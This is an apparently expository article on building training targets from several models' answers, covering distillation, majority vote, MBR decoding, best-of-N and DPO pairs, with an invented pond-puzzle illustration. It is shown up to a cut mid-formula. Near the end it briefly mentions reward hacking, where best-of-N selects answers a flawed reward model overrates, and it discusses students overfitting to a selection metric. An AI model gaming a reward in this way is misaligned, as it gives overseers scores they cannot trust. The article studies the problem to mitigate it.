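# Turning several models' free-text answers into a single training target

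## Several answers, one training target

Developers often train one language model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. This is called knowledge distillation. In self-training, a model learns from its own answers, so it is both teacher and student. The training target is whatever the student learns to reproduce, prefer or earn reward for on a given prompt.

When a prompt has only one answer, that answer is the training target. But a developer may have several teachers, or may run one teacher many times on the same prompt. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so two runs rarely produce identical text. Either way, the developer has a pool of answers to one prompt, and most training methods need a smaller target than the whole pool.

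Reducing several answers to one is easy with an answer key. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), the teacher attempted each training problem in rounds of 4 to 64 tries until it produced a correct answer, and the pipeline then picked one of the correct answers at random. This gave a training text for 1,363 of 1,373 problems. Requests for advice or an explanation rarely come with a key, so the pipeline has to work from the answers themselves. Whatever it treats as correct is a pseudo-label, an answer that nobody has checked.

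### Why not keep the whole pool

The plainest reason to reduce several models' answers to one training target is money. A developer could instead keep every model and combine their answers each time a user asks something, but every question would then take one run per model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes an ensemble of the 50 best out of 5,000 variants of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the original model scored 79.8 and the ensemble 87.1. A single student trained on the ensemble's answers scored 84.3, so it kept 4.5 of the 7.3 points gained and needed only one run per question. With the largest models, an ensemble is hardly an option. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) notes that one copy of a frontier open-weight model already takes terabytes of memory.

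A single answer is also a noisy training target. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of five sampled answers is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 25 is wrong about 85% of the time. For questions with two possible answers, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error in majority labels exactly into two parts. One part comes from chance in sampling and shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. The other comes from questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, and more samples don't reduce it.

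A developer also wouldn't want the student to imitate every answer in the pool equally. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject. A student that learns equally from every answer will tend to give wrong ones about as often as the teachers did.

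### What a training loss takes in

The remaining reason to combine the answers is that common training losses can't take seven loosely related paragraphs as a target. A loss is the formula training uses to measure how far the student is from its target, and the common ones work with a text, a distribution, a pair of texts or a number.

Supervised fine-tuning takes a text. At each position in the target text, training raises the probability that the student gives to the next token (a word or a piece of one). For a prompt x and a target text y the loss is

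L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where p is the student's probability. Nothing here rules out several texts for one prompt; they simply become several training examples. Wang, Briakou and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Throw Away Data*, did exactly this for translation, and students that saw several high-scoring answers per sentence mostly beat students that saw only the top one. Random samples from the teacher brought no such gain. So the cut to a single text is partly a convention, but some kind of selection does seem to matter.

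If the developer can read the teacher's internal probabilities, the target at each position can be the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens. This is called soft, or word-level, distillation. But companies that sell access to a model often return only text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the soft target is then reduced to the one token the teacher produced, and distillation becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

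Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, takes a preference pair: a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ to the same prompt. The loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] )

Here π is the student, π₀ is a frozen reference model (usually the student as it stood after supervised fine-tuning), β sets how closely the student must stay to that reference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the steps are larger for pairs that the student still ranks the wrong way round. In the original method, people choose the preferred answer. When an automatic rule chooses instead, it also selects an answer to reject, so the student can be trained to avoid a correct answer.

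In reinforcement learning, the student generates an answer, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce answers that received a high one. When no grader is available, the reward can come from a pseudo-label. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model answers a question 64 times, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. An attempt receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

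### Sequence-level distillation

The habit of training on one whole machine-written answer per prompt owes much to translation research, and in particular to Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Their teacher translated English into German and had 221 million parameters, which was large for the time. Ideally, a smaller student would match the teacher's probabilities over complete translations:

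L = −Σ q(t | s) log p(t | s)

where s is the English sentence, t runs over every possible German sentence, q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. The sum has exponentially many terms, so nobody can compute it. Kim and Rush replaced the whole distribution q with its single most probable translation, or rather with the best one that beam search could find. (Beam search builds a sentence word by word and keeps only the few most probable beginnings.) If ŷ is that translation, the loss shrinks to −log p(ŷ | s), which is supervised fine-tuning on ŷ. The recipe is then to train a teacher, let it translate the training set, and train the student on the result.

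This approximation worked, although it looks poor, as Kim and Rush say themselves. On the German task, the top output held 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average, and a beam of five held 2.8%. A student with 84 million parameters still scored 18.9 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations, after training on the teacher's translations, compared with 14.7 after training on human ones. The teacher scored 19.5 with beam search, and the student ran about ten times faster.

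Kim and Rush suspect that the student does better because it no longer uses its parameters to model the whole space of translations, only the region around the teacher's top output. Consistent with this, the student's own top output held 0.9% of its probability under ordinary training and 16.9% after distillation. *One Reference Is Not Enough* (2022) describes the same effect in the training data, which distillation makes less complex and more deterministic. Although the student translated better after distillation, its perplexity on the human test translations rose from 8.2 to 22.7, meaning that it gave less probability to the wording human translators chose.

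Kim and Rush also tried a variant in which they took 35 candidates from the teacher's beam and kept the one closest to the human translation. This improved the student a little further (from 19.0 to 19.3 with beam search). A pipeline without a human reference needs another way to choose among candidates.

*KD4MT* (De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues, 2026) surveys 105 papers on distillation for translation and still treats the basic recipe as one of the two standard approaches, alongside word-level distillation. In roughly half of those papers the teacher and the student are the same size, so compression is no longer the only aim. *KD4MT* also concludes that generating several candidates per sentence and filtering them works better than relying on one.

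### Selecting, writing and averaging

A method can select one answer from the pool. Majority vote selects the most common final answer, with answers matched exactly. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding selects the answer with the highest average similarity to the pool. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that majority vote is the special case of MBR in which similarity is 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise. Best-of-N scores each answer separately, usually with a model trained to grade, and keeps the one with the highest score. Any selection method returns an answer that some model gave, so the result can be no better than the best answer in the pool.

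A method can instead have a model read the pool and write a new answer. The new answer can combine the correct parts of several flawed answers, but it can also contain a mistake that none of them had.

Averaging probabilities happens before any answer exists. Each teacher gives a distribution over the next token, the method averages these distributions, and the student learns to match the average. Bertsch and colleagues leave this outside their MBR framework because it operates on partial outputs rather than finished ones. Averaging also requires the teachers' probabilities, so it can't be used with a commercial service that returns only text.

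When one model supplies every answer in the pool, the answer frequencies estimate that model's probabilities, so a vote mostly identifies the answer the model was already most likely to give. With several models, the pool is a sample from a mixture of their distributions, and one model may not repeat another's mistake, though different models share many mistakes.

Some evidence about these methods comes from experiments that only pick an answer to give a user at test time, and some comes from experiments that use the pick in training. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) sampled one model several times at test time and asked it which response was most consistent with the others. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes the same procedure as a source of training reward. A bad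 pick at test time spoils one reply, whereas a bad training target changes the student's weights and can affect its replies to other prompts.

Better answers don't always make better students, so test-time results may not carry over directly to training. In the translation experiments of Wang and colleagues, the weakest teacher produced some of the best small students. The term "test-time" can also be misleading. The "test-time reinforcement learning" of Zuo and colleagues updates the model's weights on unlabelled test questions, so it counts as training.

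### Seven answers about a pond

The methods are easier to compare on a small, invented pool of answers. The prompt is an old physics puzzle. Someone in a boat on a pond throws a rock overboard, and it sinks. Does the pond's water level rise, fall or stay the same?

The water level falls. In the boat, the rock makes the hull displace the rock's weight in water, but on the bottom it displaces only its own volume, as Plus' *Ship of Fools* (2003) explains. Stony Brook University's *Buoyancy* presents the puzzle as a counterintuitive classroom demonstration and suggests that students vote on the outcome first. Current models can solve it. In Logic Puzzles' *Rocky Waters* (2026), a correct solution by GPT-6 Astra Pro gives the example of a rock three times as dense as water, which displaces three rock-volumes of water while afloat and one after it sinks. The wrong answers below are therefore illustrations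 and aren't evidence of how often such models fail.

Seven models answer once each:

| Label | Answer | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | The water level rises, because the rock now takes up space in the pond. | rises (wrong) |
| R2 | The water level rises because the rock now takes up space in the pond. | rises (wrong) |
| R3 | The water level will rise, because the rock now takes up space in the pond. | rises (wrong) |
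| F1 | The water level falls, because the rock displaced its weight in water and now displaces only its volume. | falls (right) |
| F2 | The water level falls: afloat, the rock displaced its weight in water; sunk, it displaces only its volume. | falls (right) |
| F3 | Down a little. The lighter boat gives back more room than the stone takes up. | falls (right) |
| F4 | A thin ring of wet mud would appear along the bank, since a stone pushes aside more water afloat than sunk. | falls (right) |

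The right answer wins 4 to 3 when votes are counted by meaning. Exact string matching misses that majority because no two of the seven texts are identical (R1 and R2 differ by a comma), so each gets one vote and all seven tie. A developer might instead use a script that searches for "rise" or "fall". The script finds "rise" in three answers, "fall" in two, and neither word in F3 or F4, so the wrong answer wins 3 to 2.

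Real pools of answers have the same problem. Chen and colleagues show a question whose answer is a list, and no two responses gave the same one. Some questions, unlike the pond one, also have several right answers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out that most methods in the TTRL family still build or weight their labels by frequency, which is poorly suited to such questions.

Methods that compare answers by degree need similarity scores. These are invented as well, on a scale where 1 means identical:

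| Pair | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Any two of R1, R2, R3 | 0.9 |
| F1 and F2 | 0.9 |
| Any R with F1 or F2 | 0.6 |
| F1 or F2 with F3 or F4 | 0.4 |
| F3 and F4 | 0.4 |
| Any R with F3 or F4 | 0.3 |

The scores reflect both meaning and wording. F1 agrees with F3 and contradicts R1, but it is closer to R1 because F1 and R1 share a sentence pattern.

F3 and F4 are unusual valid phrasings, meaning acceptable answers whose wording or format differs from most of the pool. Discarding answers because they are unusual is often reasonable. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) sampled single models repeatedly and placed the answers in a space where similar texts lie close together. Answers near the edge were substantially less accurate than answers near the centre. However, this was a test-time study of average accuracy, and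 an average is little help in judging whether a particular unusual answer is acceptable.

Removing F2 and F4 leaves five answers, R1, R2, R3, F1 and F3, and the right answer loses 3 to 2. F1 and F3 are now correct minority answers, meaning right answers that fewer members of the pool gave than some wrong one. In the seven-answer pool, better matching of answers by meaning is enough, because the votes from F3 and F4 decide the result. In the five-answer pool, even perfect matching gives the wrong answer a 3 to 2 majority, so a method needs evidence besides agreement to recover F1, such as a check of the physics.

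## Minimum Bayes risk decoding as a teacher for translation models

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding requires only a score for how similar two answers are, whereas majority vote requires answers that match exactly, which two translations of a long sentence rarely do. Most of the evidence on training student models with MBR comes from machine translation, where researchers already had automatic scores for comparing translations.

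### Scoring every pair

In decision theory, the risk of a choice is the loss it leads to on average. The ideal translation would have the lowest risk, or equivalently the highest expected utility, measured against all the translations that competent people might write. Nobody has that distribution, so MBR substitutes samples from the model:

ŷ = argmax over h in H of (1/|R|) Σᵣ u(h, r)

H is the set of candidates, r runs over the set of references R, and the utility function u scores candidate h as if r were a correct human answer. Researchers usually use one pool for both sets. Bertsch and colleagues point out that separate sets often work better, because the references should represent the whole range of outputs while the candidates only need to cover the good ones. With a single pool, the procedure is:

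1. Sample n answers to the prompt.
2. Score each answer against every answer in the pool.
3. Average the scores of each answer.
4. Keep the answer with the highest average.

The second step takes the most computation, since the number of scores grows with the square of n. A pool of 256 answers needs 65,536 scores, and the better utility functions for translation are neural networks. *MBRS* (Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library that includes several versions needing less computation. One merges all the references into a single averaged representation, so the computation grows only in proportion to n. Another drops weak candidates before scoring them against every reference.

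### The pond pool under two utility functions

With the invented similarity scores from the pond puzzle, R1 scores 0.9 against R2 and R3, 0.6 against F1 and F2, and 0.3 against F3 and F4. That adds up to 3.6, or an average of 0.60 over the six other answers. F1 scores 0.9 against F2, 0.6 against each of the three R answers and 0.4 against F3 and F4, which averages 0.583. (The formula also counts each answer's score of 1 against itself. This adds the same amount to every total, so the order doesn't change.)

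| Answers | Average similarity | Average if only the verdict counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1, R2, R3 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| F1, F2 (right) | 0.583 | 0.50 |
| F3, F4 (right) | 0.35 | 0.50 |

MBR therefore selects a wrong answer by a small margin, although four of the seven are right. If the utility function scored the similarity of F1 to F3 and F4 at 0.5 instead of 0.4, F1 would average 0.617 and MBR would select it.

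The last column uses a utility of 1 when two answers give the same verdict and 0 when they don't. Each right answer now agrees with three of the other six and each wrong one with two, so the right verdict wins. This is again a majority vote, with the answers sorted by meaning without error. The four right answers tie, so F3 is as likely to become the training target as F1. In the five-answer pool (R1, R2, R3, F1 and F3), a wrong answer wins under both utility functions.

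A translation has no separate final answer to extract, so the utility function has to score whole sentences, and the kinds of errors it misses affect which translation it selects.

### Finetuning on MBR output

In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) proposed running MBR once, during training. They followed Kim and Rush's method, except that the teacher selects its translations with MBR. The finished student uses ordinary beam search. The teacher sampled 256 translations per English sentence, excluding any next token with a probability below 0.02. The utility function was BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. Scoring took about 7.65 minutes per sentence on one Google TPUv4 chip. At that rate, scoring 200,000 sentences takes 5,000 chips about five hours.

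The same experiments included a method that needs less compute, quality estimation (QE), which is best-of-N for translation. A QE model scores each candidate against the English sentence, without a reference translation. A pool of 256 candidates therefore needs only 256 scores, which took about four seconds to compute on an older chip.

The student had 375 million parameters and could already translate English into German. It then trained further on one of several sets of targets. The scores are on Comet20, another neural metric:

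| Targets for further training | Sentences | Comet20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | – | 57.79 |
| Its own beam-search output | 30,426 | 57.08 |
| Its own MBR selections | 30,426 | 58.02 |
| Its own QE selections | 30,426 | 59.63 |
| Human references | 30,426 | 60.95 |
| Its own MBR selections | 200,000 | 59.94 |
| Its own QE selections | 200,000 | 60.49 |
| QE selections from PaLM-2 | 200,000 | 62.34 |
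| MBR selections from PaLM-2 | 200,000 | 63.51 |

Training the model on its own beam-search output lowered quality. This doesn't contradict Kim and Rush, who trained students on the beam-search output of a larger teacher. The model presumably had little to learn from its own most probable translations. Selecting from a pool of samples provided better training targets, even though the same model had generated the whole pool.

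The last row and the human references differ in more than their targets. The PaLM-2 data covers over six times as many sentences, and PaLM-2, a large language model from Google, was itself first trained on the human references. On the same 30,426 sentences, training on the student's own MBR selections improved the score by 0.23 points, while training on human references improved it by 3.16.

A cleaner test of the selection step uses the student already trained on references. Further training on PaLM-2's greedy translations, which are built by taking the most probable token at every step, raised its score from 60.95 to 61.61. Training on PaLM-2's MBR selections instead raised it to 63.62. The teacher was the same, so roughly two points seem to come from sampling a pool of translations and selecting from it.

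QE produced better students than MBR when the small model generated its own training data, but MBR produced better ones when PaLM-2 generated the data. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that the small model's samples are too poor to serve as references. That seems plausible, since MBR draws both its candidates and its references from those samples, whereas QE draws only its candidates from them.

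### Overfitting to the utility function

Finkelstein and colleagues don't trust BLEURT to evaluate students whose training data it selected, because a student can score well by learning whatever BLEURT overrates. In their own results, the base model with MBR decoding at test time scored 81.09 on BLEURT, well above the 78.38 of the top system in the 2022 WMT translation competition, but it scored lower than that system on Comet20, 59.35 against 63.26. Using MBR twice can also lower scores. The student trained on its own MBR selections from the smaller dataset scored 58.02 with beam search and only 55.21 with a second round of MBR at test time.

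Comet20 isn't a fully independent metric either, because it was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT. The researchers therefore also report MetricX-23, on which scores closer to zero are better. The student trained on PaLM-2's MBR data scored −0.64, compared with −0.68 for the student trained on references. Professional translators also marked errors in the output of five systems, and their ranking agreed with Comet20's. But all the finetuned students they rated had been trained on references or QE selections, so only automatic metrics support the claim that MBR targets can beat human references.

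Later work supports this concern. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tested five utility functions on pools of 256 English-to-German translations. With BLEURT as the utility, BLEURT rose by 7.4 points over a baseline without MBR, while BLEU fell by 1.4. With Comet as the utility, Comet rose by 8.0 and BLEURT by 3.3, while BLEU fell by 0.5. In standard MBR with 256 references, whichever metric was used as the utility improved the most.

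BLEU penalises good paraphrases, so a lower score doesn't prove that a translation is worse. Human ratings are better evidence. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had raters mark the errors in Gemini 1.0 Pro's translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs. MBR or QE selection with a single metric did no better than greedy decoding. Neural metrics still scored the selected translations higher, including metrics that weren't used to select them. The researchers think MBR may select fluent but inaccurate translations. Earlier human evaluations had favoured MBR over greedy decoding, so the result may not hold for every model and metric.

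Bertsch and colleagues cite findings that MBR with BLEU selects shorter sentences, and that MBR with Comet leads to more errors in names and numbers because Comet is not sensitive enough to them. Such errors would be bad in training targets because they recur across many sentences, and a student model could learn them as a pattern.

Switching to another metric for evaluation only partly solves the problem. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found a correlation of 0.75 between the scores that BLEURT and a later version of Comet gave to individual translations. A related metric, such as Comet20 in the experiments of Finkelstein and colleagues, may be less biased than the one used for selection, but it will still be biased. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a stricter procedure, which uses one QE model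 for selection only, five other metrics for evaluation, and human ratings for one language pair.

The bias may be weaker after training than at test time. Pombal and colleagues also trained small models on existing translation data filtered with a metric. On each metric, the model trained on data filtered with that metric scored highest, but word-overlap scores, which fell when a neural metric was the utility for MBR decoding, usually improved too. The PaLM-2 MBR student of Finkelstein and colleagues fits this pattern, since its chrF score, which measures character overlap, rose from 82.54 to 84.55. The comparison is only suggestive, because filtering a dataset is a milder intervention than choosing one of 256 answers to the same prompt.

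Both proposed remedies have been tested only for selecting translations at test time. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates separately by many metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. One combination of metrics significantly beat greedy decoding in human ratings. Soetedjo and colleagues arranged the pairwise scores in a matrix and used singular value decomposition to keep only its strongest patterns before averaging the scores. This improved results across a range of metrics when the utility was a neural network, but it separated signal from noise poorly when the utility was a word-overlap score.

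### Training on the top n

Wang and colleagues use the name MBR-n for their method of training on the n highest-ranked answers instead of only the top one. For a source sentence s with selected translations Y, the student's loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(y | s), summed over y in Y

The pool again had 256 samples and BLEURT was the utility. These are BLEURT scores for two sizes of PaLM 2 student, all with the same larger PaLM 2 model as teacher:

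| Student | Beam search | MBR, top 1 | MBR, top 5 | MBR, top 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller, English to German | 0.663 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.686 |
| Larger, English to German | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Smaller, English to Japanese | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.551 | 0.565 |
| Larger, English to Japanese | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.685 | 0.689 |

The smaller student gained more from the extra answers. The larger one already scored close to the teacher in German, which left little room for improvement. When the larger student's teacher was the same size as the student, the student's German score peaked at five answers and was slightly below the single-answer result at forty.

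The control students trained on 5 to 40 random samples per sentence. They did only about as well as students trained on beam-search output or human references, so the extra training text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

BLEURT was used both to select the targets and to score the students in that table, but a check with other metrics supports the result. For the smaller German student with a weaker teacher, BLEU was 19.5 after training on beam-search output, 16.2 after single-answer MBR and 20.9 after MBR with forty answers. Training on single answers therefore seems to have raised BLEURT in a way that lowered BLEU, while training on forty answers did not lower it. One possible reason is that BLEURT's quirks affect the top answer's score most, while forty high-ranking answers share fewer of those quirks.

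The effect on diversity is harder to explain. After training, Wang and colleagues sampled five translations per sentence from each student and measured how much they overlapped. Students trained on beam-search output produced the least varied translations, as expected. Students trained on single-answer MBR, with only one target per sentence, produced the most varied, and variety fell as n grew. The researchers had expected the opposite and leave the cause open. Single-answer students may retain more valid alternatives, or their output may simply be more uncertain, and the overlap measure doesn't distinguish the two.

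Random samples did much better in another experiment. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained 65-million-parameter students on one to ten translations per sentence from a single teacher. Most of the language pairs combined English with Swahili, Igbo or Bambara. With one translation per sentence, MBR and beam search generally gave better students than sampling. With ten, sampling generally beat beam search, and MBR gave the best students only in the pairs with Bambara, which the teacher translated worst. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the researchers chose the MBR translations with a character-overlap score and graded the students with a closely related one.

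The advantage of sampling came from variety. A Swahili student trained on only the best of ten samples for each English sentence did no better than one trained on a single random sample. Ten different translations contain more of the target language's vocabulary, which helps when there are only 100,000 source sentences. With a million sentences, sampling was no longer consistently better. Vocabulary may also explain why random samples didn't help in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, whose students were pretrained language models that had probably already learned most of the German vocabulary.

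Keeping more answers from the pond pool would include some of the correct ones, but the top three are all wrong. F1 and F2 rank next, and F3 and F4, which are phrased unusually, rank last. A student would have to train on nearly the whole pool to learn from either F3 or F4.

### Preference pairs from MBR scores

MBR scores can also supply a preference pair for DPO. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, used them this way for a related task, in which a model marks the errors in a translation and labels each as major or minor. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produced 256 annotations of each translation. The one with the highest MBR score became the preferred answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. They then trained the same model on these pairs, so this is self-training.

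The choice of utility function mattered here too. The standard score for the task, F1, measures how well two sets of marked characters overlap. If the reference has no errors marked, every candidate that marks something gets zero, whether it marks one minor error or ten serious ones. The researchers therefore designed a variant, SoftF1, that gives partial credit.

| Method | SoftF1 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
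| Original model, greedy | 0.922 | 0.475 |
| Majority vote over 256 annotations | 0.922 | 0.534 |
| MBR over 256 annotations | 0.932 | 0.513 |
| Student after DPO, greedy | 0.938 | 0.538 |

The student matched or beat full MBR while generating one annotation instead of 256. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the SoftF1 scores favour MBR and the student, because SoftF1 was used to select the training pairs. The student's F1 score is better evidence because F1 wasn't used for selection, although the two measures are related.

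To measure how much MBR missed, Lyu and colleagues also picked the model's candidate closest to the human annotation, which gave a SoftF1 of 0.981. The candidates therefore included much better annotations than those MBR selected by agreement. The true gap is probably smaller, because each translation had only one human annotation and annotators often disagree.

Rejecting the lowest-ranked answer is riskier than ignoring it. In the pond pool, this recipe would pair R1, R2 or R3 as the preferred answer with F3 or F4 as the rejected one. The student would then learn to give a wrong answer and avoid a right one, because the right one had unusual wording.

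### Pools from several models

In all these training experiments, each pool of answers came from a single teacher. Wang and colleagues came closest to combining teachers when they trained a small student on one teacher's selections and then on another's. Training on the weaker teacher first and the stronger one second raised BLEURT from 0.713 to 0.718, while the reverse order brought no gain over the weaker teacher alone.

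The MBR formula can be applied to answers from more than one model. Bertsch and colleagues list several earlier systems that did this, including one from 2018 that used sentence-embedding similarity as the utility. Models have equal weight in the average if they contribute the same number of answers. A model that contributes more answers also contributes more references, so it has more influence on which answer is chosen.

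Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, tested this with language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using BERTScore, a neural similarity score, as the utility. On German-to-English translation, MBR over ten answers from one model gave an average BLEU score of 24.6. Pooling answers from two models raised it to 26.7, and from three models to 29.1. Comet scores rose too, from 80.2 to 83.1 with three models. These are test-time results, and no student was trained on the selected answers.

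The comparison favours the joint pools because the baseline is the average single model, which may be well below the best one, and because a pool from three models holds thirty answers instead of ten. But another version of the method suggests that agreement across models is useful in itself. It also used thirty answers from three models, but compared each answer only with others from the same model. This cut comparisons from 900 to 300, and BLEU fell from 29.1 to 26.5.

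In a separate experiment, Daheim and colleagues used the same number of comparisons for a single model as for several. Four versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, each finetuned in its own training run, together scored 21.2 BLEU on English-to-German translation, while a single version scored 19.7. Across their experiments, the gains were larger when the models' outputs differed more from one another.

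## Minimum Bayes risk decoding on requests with many good answers

Good translations of a sentence mostly agree in meaning even when their wording differs, but good answers to a request for advice may recommend different things, and a good summary can be one sentence, a page or a list. This makes MBR harder in two ways. The utility function has to score good answers highly even when they share few words, and the answer with the highest average utility may partly resemble several kinds of good answer without being a good example of any. The experiments in this section again draw each pool from a single model.

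### A judge model as the utility function

Language models grade other models' answers more reliably when they have a human-written reference to compare with, but open-ended requests rarely come with one. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) uses the other answers in the pool as references. Its judge, Prometheus-2-7B, is a 7-billion-parameter model trained for grading. The judge reads the prompt, a scoring guide, a candidate and one other answer presented as the reference, then scores the candidate from 1 to 5. This score serves as the utility.

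They tested five Llama chat models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with 30 candidates per prompt. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o compares answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's answers and the win rate is adjusted for length. These are the average changes from greedy decoding, in percentage points:

| Selection method | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 |
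| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.7 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 |
| MBR with ROUGE (word overlap) | +1.3 |
| MBR with SFR-Embedder | −1.4 |
| Longest answer | −3.5 |

SFR-Embedder turns each text into a vector, and the utility is the similarity between two vectors. Wu and colleagues suspect that embedding models miss small differences between answers to the same prompt. SFR-Embedder also favoured long answers. Another embedding model, Nomic, gained 1.6 points on the two Llama models they tried it with, so the result doesn't rule out embeddings in general.

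Best-of-N used the same judge without a reference, so the gap of almost two points comes from comparing answers with one another. A reference may help the judge grade, or averaging 30 grades may cancel out some of its mistakes, while best-of-N relies on a single grade. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

Best-of-N can also match MBR when it uses a better grader. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded out of ten, best-of-N with the reward model Starling-RM-7B gained 0.34 points over greedy decoding, slightly more than the 0.28 from MBR with Prometheus. Starling gives fractional scores, so it can rank answers that would get the same whole-number score from Prometheus.

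Unusual answers had two disadvantages in this setup. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which keeps a model close to its most probable wording, so few unusual answers would have entered the pool. When they used general chat models as judges, they also told them that the reference was the best possible answer from a human expert, which it wasn't, and to look for answers that share its "content and style", so a correct answer in a different style should lose points. The criteria in the scoring guide for Prometheus are accuracy, depth and creativity instead, which seem less likely to penalise a difference in style.

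### Training on the judge's scores

To avoid running MBR for every user request, Wu and colleagues trained models on its choices. They started with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters that they had finetuned on 3,000 examples from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. Each model then generated 12 answers to each of 3,000 new prompts. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues used the answers with the highest and lowest MBR scores as the preference pair for DPO, as Lyu and colleagues did in their error-marking experiment. They ran two more rounds, each with the newly trained model and fresh prompts. *Semantic Voting* (2025) also pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, but computes the scores from sentence embeddings.

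These are the AlpacaEval win rates:

| Model | 7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO, greedy | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Before DPO, MBR over 30 answers | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 UltraChat examples, greedy | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| After DPO on best-of-N pairs, greedy | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| After DPO on MBR pairs, greedy | 8.9 | 15.3 |

The larger student did better with one greedy answer than its starting model did when MBR chose from 30 answers. The smaller student kept about three quarters of the gain from MBR. In a small human study with 60 prompts, volunteers preferred the larger student 47% of the time and its starting model 10% of the time, and the rest were ties.

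The rejected answers seem to matter a lot. When Wu and colleagues trained the 7B model only to imitate the top MBR answer, its win rate never exceeded 6.8. In a separate test on MT-Bench, they compared the MBR ranking of each pool with GPT-4o's grades for the same answers. The average rank correlation was only 0.12 with Prometheus as the judge and 0.14 with the best of the six judges (identical rankings would give 1). A low correlation is partly expected, because answers from one model are often about equally good and GPT-4o's grades are noisy too. Still, with a correlation this low, the bottom answer in a pool will often be no worse than several others, and DPO trains the student to avoid it anyway.

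Wu and colleagues tried one other way of forming pairs, preferring the top answer to the median and the median to the bottom. The 7B model's final win rate barely changed, at 8.88 compared with 8.86, but this scheme also rejects the bottom answer.

Test-time gains didn't always carry over to training. MBR with ROUGE improved test-time answers, but three rounds of DPO on ROUGE-based pairs raised the 7B model's score only from 5.2 to 5.4. The Prometheus students improved less on reasoning than on writing. The 7B model didn't improve at mathematics, and the 13B model got worse, perhaps because only about 0.1% of the training prompts were mathematical.

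A different scoring rule makes it less likely that training penalises an answer for being unusual. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, give each answer y to a prompt x the score

R(x, y) + β · (average similarity of y to the pool)

where R comes from a reward model and β sets the weight of agreement. They wanted to avoid reward hacking, in which best-of-N selects answers that a flawed reward model overrates. For their training experiment they sampled 128 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The preferred answer had the highest combined score, but the rejected one simply had the lowest reward. Students trained on these pairs beat students trained on ordinary best-of-N pairs on three sets of prompts, according to a separate reward model. An unusual answer is still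 less likely to become the preferred one under this rule. But it only becomes the rejected one if the reward model gives it a low score.

### When the best average falls between two good answers

Jinnai and colleagues also measured how much MBR favours the centre of a pool. They used the similarity of sentence embeddings as the utility and calculated each answer's distance from the centre along the ten directions in which the embeddings varied most. The correlation between this distance and the answer's MBR score was −0.85.

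The centre is a sensible place to look if all the good answers lie around it. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied pools in which they don't. They illustrate the problem with a distribution over numbers that has two peaks. Suppose that 60% of the samples are close to 0 and 40% are close to 10, and that the utility is minus the squared distance between two numbers. For any choice h, the average squared distance to a sample Y is

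E[(h − Y)²] = (h − μ)² + Var(Y)

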